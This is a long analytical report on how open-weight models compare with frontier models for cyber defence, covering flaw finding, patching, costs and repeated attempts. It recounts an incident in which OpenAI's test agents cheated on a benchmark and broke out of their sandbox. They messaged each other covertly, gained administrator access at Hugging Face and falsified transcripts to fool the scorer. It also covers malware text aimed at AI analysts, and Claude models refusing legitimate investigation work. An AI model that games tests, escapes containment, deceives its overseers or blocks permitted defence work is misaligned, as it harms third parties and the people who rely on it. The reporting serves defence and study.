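Using several models doesn't necessarily catch the flaws that one model misses. For *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), Semgrep used five models to scan a difficult program with 27 known flaws, running each model five times. All five models found the same four flaws, some found another four, and none found the remaining 19. Kimi K2.7 alone found seven of the eight. Semgrep concludes that a defender can't get around these blind spots by adding models.

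That is true of the 19, but diversity still had some benefit. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each found only four flaws, and adding Kimi K2.7 to either would have raised the total to at least seven. The open models' extra finds were unreliable, appearing in only one or two of the five scans. Semgrep didn't count false alarms in this experiment, so the extra finds may also have come with more false alarms to check.

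About half of the missed flaws were spread across many parts of the program. The others were simple but in unfamiliar places. The models found the missing check in code for downloading files, the usual textbook example, but missed the same mistake in code for listing documents. Semgrep wrote that "what's missing isn't a smarter model". A month later, Opus 5 found 59% of the flaws in the wider benchmark, which made that claim look doubtful.

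### Confirming that a flaw is real

False alarms can easily outnumber real finds because most code is sound. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed. A model that finds all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions, as AISLE's models did on the repaired code, would produce about 6,660 false alarms. Ordinary code should cause fewer, because repaired code closely resembles the flawed version. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms for 10 real flaws.

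Running the code is the most convincing way to separate real flaws from false alarms. Provos argues that defenders need a working demonstration of each flaw, because theories based on reading the code alone waste too much of their time. This complicates Fort's argument that building attacks matters less for defence. Defenders need some of an attacker's skill to show that a flaw is real, even though most don't need a finished attack. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms partly because it is so good at building attacks.

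CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 past software flaws. The model gets a description of each flaw and has to make the program crash in a way that the repaired version does not. Because the flaws are described in advance, the benchmark doesn't test finding them, though people often say it does. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

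That lead means little. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that a system of several cooperating agents scored 84.8% with GLM-5.2 and 84.0% with GLM-5.1. When three generations of a model get nearly the same score, the test has probably stopped measuring differences between them. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. It estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that models also lose points by crashing the program through a different flaw. CyberGym therefore shows that open models can confirm many flaws once someone has described them, but not whether they do this as well as frontier models. A high score on CyberGym is also a poor guide to how well a model searches for flaws, since GLM-5.3 found only 14% of those in Semgrep's test.

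Judging how serious a flaw is may require more ability than demonstrating that it exists. Provos switched from GLM-5.1 to Opus 4.7 to judge severity because he considered Opus stronger at deep analysis. Opus refused to complete a working attack, which left him with only partial evidence. An open-weight model on his own machine might have been less capable but also less likely to refuse.

Frontier models also need human review. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that when Palo Alto Networks used Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5, about 30% of the findings were false alarms. The rate fell after the company adapted the models to its own products. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview less impressive at validating attacks than at other parts of the work, and sometimes too literal.

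### Fixing flaws

Repairing software flaws is difficult even for the best models. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious, complex flaws in real software. They let the models write a repair in one attempt, improve it using automatic checks, or explore freely. They also varied the instructions and sometimes gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, as a hurried developer might.

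A repair counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models rarely succeeded. They often blocked only some of the known exploits, or added a check that passed the tests but didn't correct the underlying mistake. The researchers conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws. The test covered six difficult flaws, which don't represent all repair work, and some of the failures came from deliberately poor instructions. But an attacker needs only one working exploit, so a partial repair can leave a defender exposed while the flaw appears fixed.

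The experiment included no open-weight models, so it can't show how much worse a weaker model would be. The nearest evidence is from ordinary programming, where GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software engineering test, even though Opus 4.6 was four months older. Weaker models probably write worse repairs, and they may also be poor at checking a stronger model's repairs. In AISLE's test, only one model recognised the corrected FreeBSD code as safe every time. A defender who used any of the others to approve repairs would often reject good ones.

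### Spotting and investigating attacks

The evidence is thinnest on how well weaker models spot an attack in progress. The one defensive benchmark in Epoch AI's collection, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, covers part of this job. A model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules for detecting them in a system's logs, and its score depends on how well the rules work. Epoch AI combines this score with attack benchmark results into one index, so the index can't show how far open models trail in detection.

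A defender can write detection rules long before an attack, and ordinary software can then apply them. The strongest model could write the rules while it is still trusted, and people and other models could check them. Using a weaker model during the attack would then weaken the defence only slightly against methods the rules already cover, but more against new methods, which someone has to recognise as they happen. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring showed that even a frontier developer struggles to do this.

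The gap looks smaller for investigation. The security company Graphistry gave models 59 tasks that required working out what had happened in an attack. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved 28, the most of any open-weight model and as many as some closed ones. Claude Opus solved 35 when it ran in Graphistry's own scaffold.

The difference is 12 percentage points. If the two results were independent, the standard error would be about 9 points, so chance could explain it. Part of the difference may also come from the scaffold, which is Graphistry's product. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend to customers who want near-frontier performance. Hugging Face's defenders also turned to GLM-5.2 after the July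 break-in, when the safeguards on American models interfered with their work.

Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai may have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which would make GLM-5.2's investigations less independent than they seem. This suspicion is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

### Is the gap smaller in defence than in attack?

Fort believes that cheap models can already do much of the work of finding flaws, while building attacks may depend more on frontier models. If he is right, the lags measured on attack tests overstate what a defender loses by using a weaker model.

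There is some reason to expect this. A search for flaws can run many attempts in parallel, and it doesn't matter if most of them fail. But a single failed step can end a long attack, as seems to have happened to GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model also often completed the early stages of long attacks but never finished one.

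Epoch AI's June review also gives some support. On benchmarks that mostly measure building attacks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI couldn't find an equally clear jump in finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by Mozilla, attributes Mozilla's own surge both to greatly improved models and to staff becoming much better at using them.

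Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides similar evidence. Its developers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw, and the lead developer saw no sign that it searched better than the earlier tools. However, curl is small and unusually well checked, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because saturated benchmarks can hide a gap between models, and Epoch AI notes that every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was saturated. Semgrep's August test is a partial exception because it measures recall and the scores are far from 100%. On the 400-point scale, GLM-5.2 was about 350 points behind Opus 5 in finding missing access checks. It had been about 276 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks. The two comparisons use different closed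 models and the conversion to the scale is rough, but they give no evidence that the gap is smaller for finding flaws than for building attacks.

The next generation of open models makes the hypothesis harder to defend. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on attack-building benchmarks, but it did no better in Semgrep's test of finding flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the model could build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic had introduced the first model with that ability five months earlier. The gap in attack building was wide in spring but had narrowed considerably by autumn.

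In a fair test, evaluators would give open and closed models the same unfamiliar programs, scaffold and budget. They would compare how many flaws each model found at an equal rate of false alarms, then ask the models to build attacks with the flaws. If open models trailed by as many months at finding flaws as at building attacks, the hypothesis would be wrong. It would also be evidence against the hypothesis if a frontier model found dozens of serious flaws in programs that defenders had already searched thoroughly with weaker models. A few more results like curl's would support it.

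For now, weaker models seem to do best at recognising a common kind of flaw in a small piece of code, reproducing a flaw that someone has described, and investigating an attack from its records. They seem to do poorly at searching an unfamiliar program for every flaw an attacker might find. A defender who needs only the first three tasks loses little by using an open model, but one responsible for a large program also needs to do that search.

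### Where a better model would not help much

Project Glasswing gave defenders one of the strongest models available, and they still fixed flaws slowly. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that the ledger listed 37,966 findings in early November, with 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since September.

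The ratio of one fix to 175 findings makes the problem look worse than it is, because developers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixes and 2,096 findings that Anthropic had reported to the developers responsible, or about one fix for every ten reports. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and repair quietly (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026), so the actual number of fixes is higher, though nobody outside those companies knows by how much.

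Much of the delay comes before a report is sent. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. A weaker model that found half as many, of the same quality, would still have produced more than twice as many as people could review, so a defender in this position gains little from a model that finds more.

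A frontier model's ability to sort reported flaws is more useful than its ability to find them. A model that raises fewer false alarms and picks out the most dangerous flaws saves time for the developers who review reports, and their time is the bottleneck. The developers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service because they didn't consider them security flaws, according to VulnCheck. If that is typical, more than half of the reports that developers review don't improve security. A defender with limited access to a frontier model might therefore search with a cheaper model and save the frontier model for checking the results.

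Even a correct repair doesn't protect users until they install it. Open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. By October, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could also attack Firefox this way.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the Firefox experiments cost more than $100,000 in total, including preparation. Similar attempts against Chrome cost about as much and failed. Against the most recent Firefox releases, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. These are real obstacles for an attacker, but a better repair model wouldn't have added to them. The paper recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready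 to release, and releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, while GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack took 12 hours.

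## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 intrusion is the one well-documented case of a defender using a non-frontier model against frontier-level agents acting without authorisation. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was about four months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks. The attacking agents ran mainly on an OpenAI model that nobody outside the company could use.

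### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the company used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 problems in which an agent receives a known software flaw and must write a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the screening it applies to public users. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

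Some of the problems were impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents managed to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They had guessed that the platform might hold material related to the test.

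OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model, which the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The two models are similar in size, but in its first statement OpenAI (2026) described the research model as more capable. The company never intended to release it and has since locked it away.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. They had administrator access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one machine there. They also downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary of the damage, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no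 tampering with the public models it hosts.

### Detection and containment

Hugging Face was already using a language model to separate real threats from daily noise in the signals from its security systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with discovering the attack.

The company's later, more detailed timeline is less flattering. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but nothing combined them or raised their priority as it should have. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* gives a slightly different account, in which the AI system did connect the signals but the alert never reached the on-call team. In both accounts, the software detected signs of the attack, but the people who could act on them didn't find out in time.

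Hugging Face says the agents spread through its systems over the weekend of July 11 and 12. About 12,700 of the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered date from that Saturday onwards. The security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday, July 13, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC. The agents needed several hours to gain administrator access, so a responder who had acted on Saturday might have prevented the worst of the intrusion. Hugging Face has since made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

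OpenAI's staff were slow to respond too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, almost two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

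A stronger model would probably not have shortened either delay unless it was allowed to act without waiting for a person, which has its own risks. Tech Trenches describes OpenSec, an experiment published in February 2026 in which AI agents responded to simulated incidents that included text designed to mislead them. GPT-5.2 took containment measures in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more restrained, with a rate of 45%. Newer models may do better, but with error rates like these, an automatic responder would have caught the intrusion sooner and might also have shut down a lot of legitimate work.

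After cutting off the agents, Hugging Face closed the routes they had used to get in and replaced the affected passwords and keys. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the security industry's post-mortem, wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that the company also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code that responders could not tell from real malicious software.

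### Investigating with GLM-5.2

The security team still needed to know what the agents had done and what they had taken. It first gave the attack records to Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to Hugging Face's report, quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The records were full of real attack commands, and Hugging Face says the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

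Fable's safeguards were unusually strict. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had made the service switch to a weaker model. But Opus refused as well, so the problem wasn't limited to Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the records from leaving the company. It used a compressed version that stores each parameter in about 4 bits. CAISI had tested the model at 8 bits, so Hugging Face's copy may have scored slightly below GLM-5.2's published results.

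The model deciphered most of the data that the agents had disguised. Hugging Face also used the model to rebuild the timeline, list the passwords and keys that the agents had touched, and separate real damage from false leads. Decoding the data made a big difference because, according to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the exposed passwords and keys that the team recovered. Replacing only that quarter would have left the rest usable.

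Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, by its own estimate. It didn't time a human team or another model on the same records, but the estimate is plausible given the number of actions. At one minute per action, one person would need about 293 hours to review all 17,600, and a team of ten would need almost four working days. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would still take one person more than 100 hours to review at the same rate.

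The accuracy of the reconstruction is harder to judge. OpenAI's report gives matching dates for the intrusion, and when the two companies compared notes on July 20, two of the credentials in OpenAI's files were ones Hugging Face had already replaced. Both facts support the general outline, but OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's detailed timeline, so the two accounts aren't fully independent.

The agents' motive is also in doubt. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR, which could read the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face had only a record of what the agents did, and a stronger model reading that record might have reached the same conclusion as Hugging Face. METR also relied heavily on AI agents for its analysis and called them "often-unreliable",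 so GLM-5.2 may have made mistakes too.

The investigation also depended on some luck. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. Without those logs, GLM-5.2 would have had much less to analyse.

### What the model did not do

Press reports gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reported that it had helped contain the attack (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai). The headline of *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) credited it with stopping the attack. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack.

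Hugging Face's disclosure supports none of these claims. It describes GLM-5.2 only as a tool for analysing the records and doesn't name the model that sorted the security signals. The list of stolen passwords and keys may have helped keep the agents out afterwards, but nothing published shows that GLM-5.2 prevented or ended the intrusion.

The case is also a weak test of GLM-5.2 against a determined opponent, because the agents were not trying to defeat it. They disguised their data and removed some traces, but they aimed most of their deception at the benchmark's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If the agents had expected GLM-5.2 to read their logs, they could have tried to mislead it too.

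Other attackers have tried to mislead AI analysts. Tech Trenches describes a malicious program from 2025 that contained a message telling any AI model examining it to report it as safe. Researchers tested two models, and both ignored the message. The internet company Cloudflare later experimented on seven models and found that small amounts of deceptive text worked better than large amounts, because heavy repetition gave the deception away. Nobody has reported how GLM-5.2 would have coped with such deception from agents as capable as OpenAI's.

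The case also doesn't show that a model with a different origin can detect what the frontier model misses. Claude and the attacking models already came from different companies. Claude failed because its safeguards kept it from doing the work that GLM-5.2 did.

But a defender that wants to use a different model from the attacker's may not know which models to avoid. When Hugging Face began its investigation, it didn't know which company's model had attacked it. It found out on July 20, a week after cutting off the agents.

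### Measured and usable capability

A model's measured capability is what it can do in a test, often with its screening turned off. Its usable capability is what a particular defender can get it to do when they need it. The two can differ a lot for a hosted frontier model, and the defender may find this out only during an attack.

A simple calculation shows how many refusals it takes to cancel out a stronger model's advantage. If a model accepts a share *a* of the tasks and succeeds at a share *s* of those it accepts, the share it completes is

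usable success rate = a × s

In Graphistry's test of attack investigations, Claude Opus solved 35 of 59 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 28, or 80% as many. If Opus refused more than a fifth of such tasks, a defender would solve more of them with GLM-5.2.

Refusal rates can be that high. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 real examples from a cyber defence competition for university students. Models refused 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware and 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. They refused requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. Telling the model that the user had permission to do the work made refusals more common, so an honest explanation might not help a responder in a hurry.

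The table applies the 34.3% refusal rate to Graphistry's results.

| How the defender uses the models | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Opus, with no refusals | 59% |
| Opus, refusing 34.3% of tasks | 39% |
| GLM-5.2, with no refusals | 47% |
| Opus first, then GLM-5.2 for whatever Opus refuses | 55% |

These figures are only an illustration. The refusal rate comes from a study that used different requests and predates Fable. The calculation also assumes that a model is as likely to refuse an easy task as a hard one. In a real investigation, the loss may be larger than the table shows because the tasks depend on each other. For example, a model that refuses to decode the attacker's data can't list the passwords hidden in it. But a patient user may be able to rephrase a request or split it into parts that the model accepts.

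The last row of the table shows the best result possible with refusals, but the defender would have to send the attack records to an outside company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also told Forlini that a defender risks having its account flagged during an incident.

GLM-5.2 will help attackers as well as defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test.

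### Verified access and open release

Developers can make frontier models more usable by relaxing the safeguards for defenders they have vetted. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI does it through Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the incident and encouraged other defenders to apply.

If verified access removes most refusals, the stronger model regains its advantage, and a defender who uses GLM-5.2 instead again gives up capability. But the defender has to apply for access before an attack, and still depends on the developer. Hugging Face's new access was to models from the company whose models had attacked it. If it had joined the programme earlier, it might have unknowingly asked GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an intrusion that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in. There is no evidence that the model would have concealed the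 other agents' actions.

Hugging Face recommends vetting a capable model that can run on the company's machines and having it ready before an incident. It says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Lee also recommends preparing beforehand: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is."

David Sacks, previously the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, said the safeguards had impaired defense and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. The refusals clearly hindered Hugging Face. However, the agents that attacked it were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI says the protections on those models would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. Removing safeguards for everyone would help both investigators and attackers, whereas verified access is at least an attempt to tell them apart.

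Delangue has argued that open systems which stop one attack can help fend off millions more. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company's business is built around open models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls the argument overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. He also opposes the open release of models with dangerous capabilities.

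The critics later gained more evidence. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In an Anthropic test, a version of GLM-5.3 without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

These objections are mainly about whether developers should release such models. Once the weights are public, attackers can use them whether or not defenders do. But the benefit to defenders depends on how many of them can use an open model in an emergency, and Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do so. As Tech Trenches points out, its business is hosting models, and it already had the hardware and engineers to switch to GLM-5.2 at short notice. A hospital would have to arrange both in advance, and connect the model to its security records before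 it could investigate anything.

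## Making up the difference with computing and tools

A weaker model often costs less to run, so a defender can spend the savings on more attempts, longer attempts or better tools. How much this closes the gap with frontier models depends mainly on why the weaker model fails.

### What a run costs

In its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, AISI reported that a cyber range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI also paired each open model with a closed model of similar ability and compared their costs on tasks that both solved every time.

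| Open-weight model | Cost per task | Closed model | Cost per task | Closed model costs more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | 45 |

These savings apply to tasks on which the defender gives up no capability. The closed models were four or five months older than the open ones, so the table doesn't show what it would cost to match the July frontier. AISI used developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, which may charge more or less.

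The $1.19 run cost about 1.2 cents per million tokens. In May, CAISI listed DeepSeek's lowest price as 1.45 cents per million, so DeepSeek had probably cut its prices by July. That price is for cached input, which is text the service has already processed. An agent rereads most of its earlier work at every step, so the cached price affects the cost of a long run far more than the $1.74 per million DeepSeek charged for new input.

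CAISI's cost comparison was less favorable to DeepSeek V4 Pro than AISI's. CAISI looked for an American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Much of the saving in AISI's figures therefore comes from comparing DeepSeek with Opus, an expensive model. A defender who wants cheap computing can also get it from a small closed model.

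A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per success, because a weaker model may use more tokens and fail more often. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) divided the total cost of 39 hacking challenges by the number solved. GPT-5.5 solved 94% at $1.16 each. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 44% at $3.78 each, although it had a lower spending limit, which may have hurt its score. The smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86% at $1.45 each.

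### What it costs to own the hardware

A defender who wants to run an open model independently also needs hardware. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each have about 753 billion parameters, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory and costs roughly $40,000, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The model's size and the chip's memory determine the minimum number of chips needed to hold the model.

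| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | H100 chips | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | 19 | $760,000 |
| 8 | 753 GB | 10 | $400,000 |
| 4 | 377 GB | 5 | $200,000 |

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and servers usually hold eight chips, so the 4-bit version realistically needs at least one full server. The chips alone would cost $320,000, and the defender would also have to pay for the rest of the machine, electricity and staff. That $320,000 would buy nearly 7,000 range runs with GLM-5.2 at the advertised price. For most defenders, buying the hardware makes sense only as a way to stay independent. They could rent chips instead, as CAISI did to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, but then the cloud company controls the machines.

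Once a defender owns a server, though, extra attempts cost little more than electricity as long as the server would otherwise be idle.

### Trying again

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Kimi K3 completed AISI's range The Last Ones in one run out of ten, while the most reliable closed model completed it in seven out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once in 11 runs and a 72% chance in 12. A defender could therefore match one run of the most reliable closed model with about 12 runs of Kimi K3.

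| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 70% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 20% | 6 | 14 |
| 10% | 12 | 29 |
| 5% | 24 | 59 |
| 1% | 120 | 299 |

If the defender stops at the first success, a model with a 10% success rate needs ten runs on average and a model with a 70% rate needs 1.4. The weaker model saves money only if each of its runs costs less than a seventh as much. GLM-5.2 would not meet this condition, because it costs more than half as much per run as Opus. DeepSeek V4 Pro easily would, because 71 of its runs cost as much as one Opus run. With 71 attempts, even a 1.7% success rate per run would give a 70% chance of at least one success.

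A defender needs to know p, the chance that a single run succeeds, to plan how many runs to do, and small tests measure it badly. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The number of runs needed for a 70% chance of at least one success could then be anywhere from 3 to nearly 500.

### When another attempt doesn't help

The success rate can also be zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on this range before it ran out of tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a similar limit, 71 runs may all stop at the same step.

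McFadyen and colleagues distinguish two ways newer models improve. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve at all, which they define as succeeding in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and greater reliability on all but a medical one. Repeated attempts can make up for low reliability, but they can't extend a model's reach. On hacking puzzles, the newer models' extra reach was mostly on the harder tasks. The researchers tested only closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the results are evidence about older generations of closed models, and open-weight models might behave differently.

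An experiment by Anthropic suggests that a weaker model may need many more attempts to match a stronger one, and may never match it. Six of Anthropic's models tried to turn 18 Firefox security fixes into working demonstrations of the original flaws. Each had three attempts per flaw, with three million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 flaws, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. If Opus 4.5 had the same small chance on every flaw, it would need about 39 attempts at each to match Mythos Preview. More likely, some of the flaws were beyond its ability, in which case no number of attempts would be enough.

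The same problem arises whenever attempts are not independent. A model with an average success rate of 10% might solve one task in ten every time and never solve the other nine. Twelve attempts would then leave its score at 10%, instead of the 72% expected from independent attempts. Most models are somewhere between these extremes. In Semgrep's experiment, five models scanned a program five times each and never found 19 of its 27 known flaws.

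Repeated attempts also need a reliable way to recognise success. An attacker often has one, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. A defender has one when a model can prove it found a flaw by crashing the program. But a defender investigating a suspicious login may have ten conflicting explanations and no test to choose between them.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such a test helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts added 25 percentage points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they didn't. Even 9 points is an overestimate of the benefit, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the answers was right, and a user without the answer key wouldn't know which one to trust.

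An imperfect check is a bigger problem for a weaker model. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, about 69% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right 1% of the time, only about 17% are correct, and more attempts don't change that share.

During a live attack, the defender may have only one chance to respond. Twelve copies of a model can read the same logs at once without changing anything, but a responder can't disconnect a hospital's network twelve times to find out which response works best. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the need for only one success as an advantage for attackers. If a monitor catches 90% of intrusion attempts and the attacker makes 12 independent attempts, the monitor has a 28% chance of catching them all.

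The paper also lists advantages for defenders. For example, attacks take time, and attackers must get through every layer of defence. If a monitor has a 50% chance of detecting each of four steps, and its misses are independent, it detects at least one step 94% of the time. A weak monitor with several chances can therefore be useful, provided somebody responds to the first alarm.

### Longer attempts

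A defender can also let each attempt run longer. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at 50 million tokens cost around $10.

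Such gains quickly become expensive. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the trend continued, another 25 percentage points would take 1.25 billion tokens, or about $250 per run at AISI's average price. A company might well pay that to test its most important system, but not to examine every alert.

The cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. A small budget cuts off attempts that would have succeeded, while a very large one keeps attempts running long after they have gone wrong.

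*Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*, a Lyptus Research study quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), used 291 tasks and found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete longer tasks when given a larger token budget. With 2 million tokens, the model succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With 10 million, this time horizon rose to 10.5 hours, as The Decoder reports.

Using five times as many tokens multiplied the time horizon by 3.4. At the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus found, the frontier would take about ten months to improve that much. GLM-5, the newest open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the frontier. This suggests that a defender could erase the whole lag by spending five times as much on tokens.

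That conclusion is too optimistic. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus got the higher figure by rerunning the tasks the model had failed, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt. The longest task in the summary takes an expert 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure is an extrapolation. Lyptus also measured the gain on a frontier model. AISI and Irregular found that older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones, so GLM-5 might gain less than GPT-5.3 Codex.

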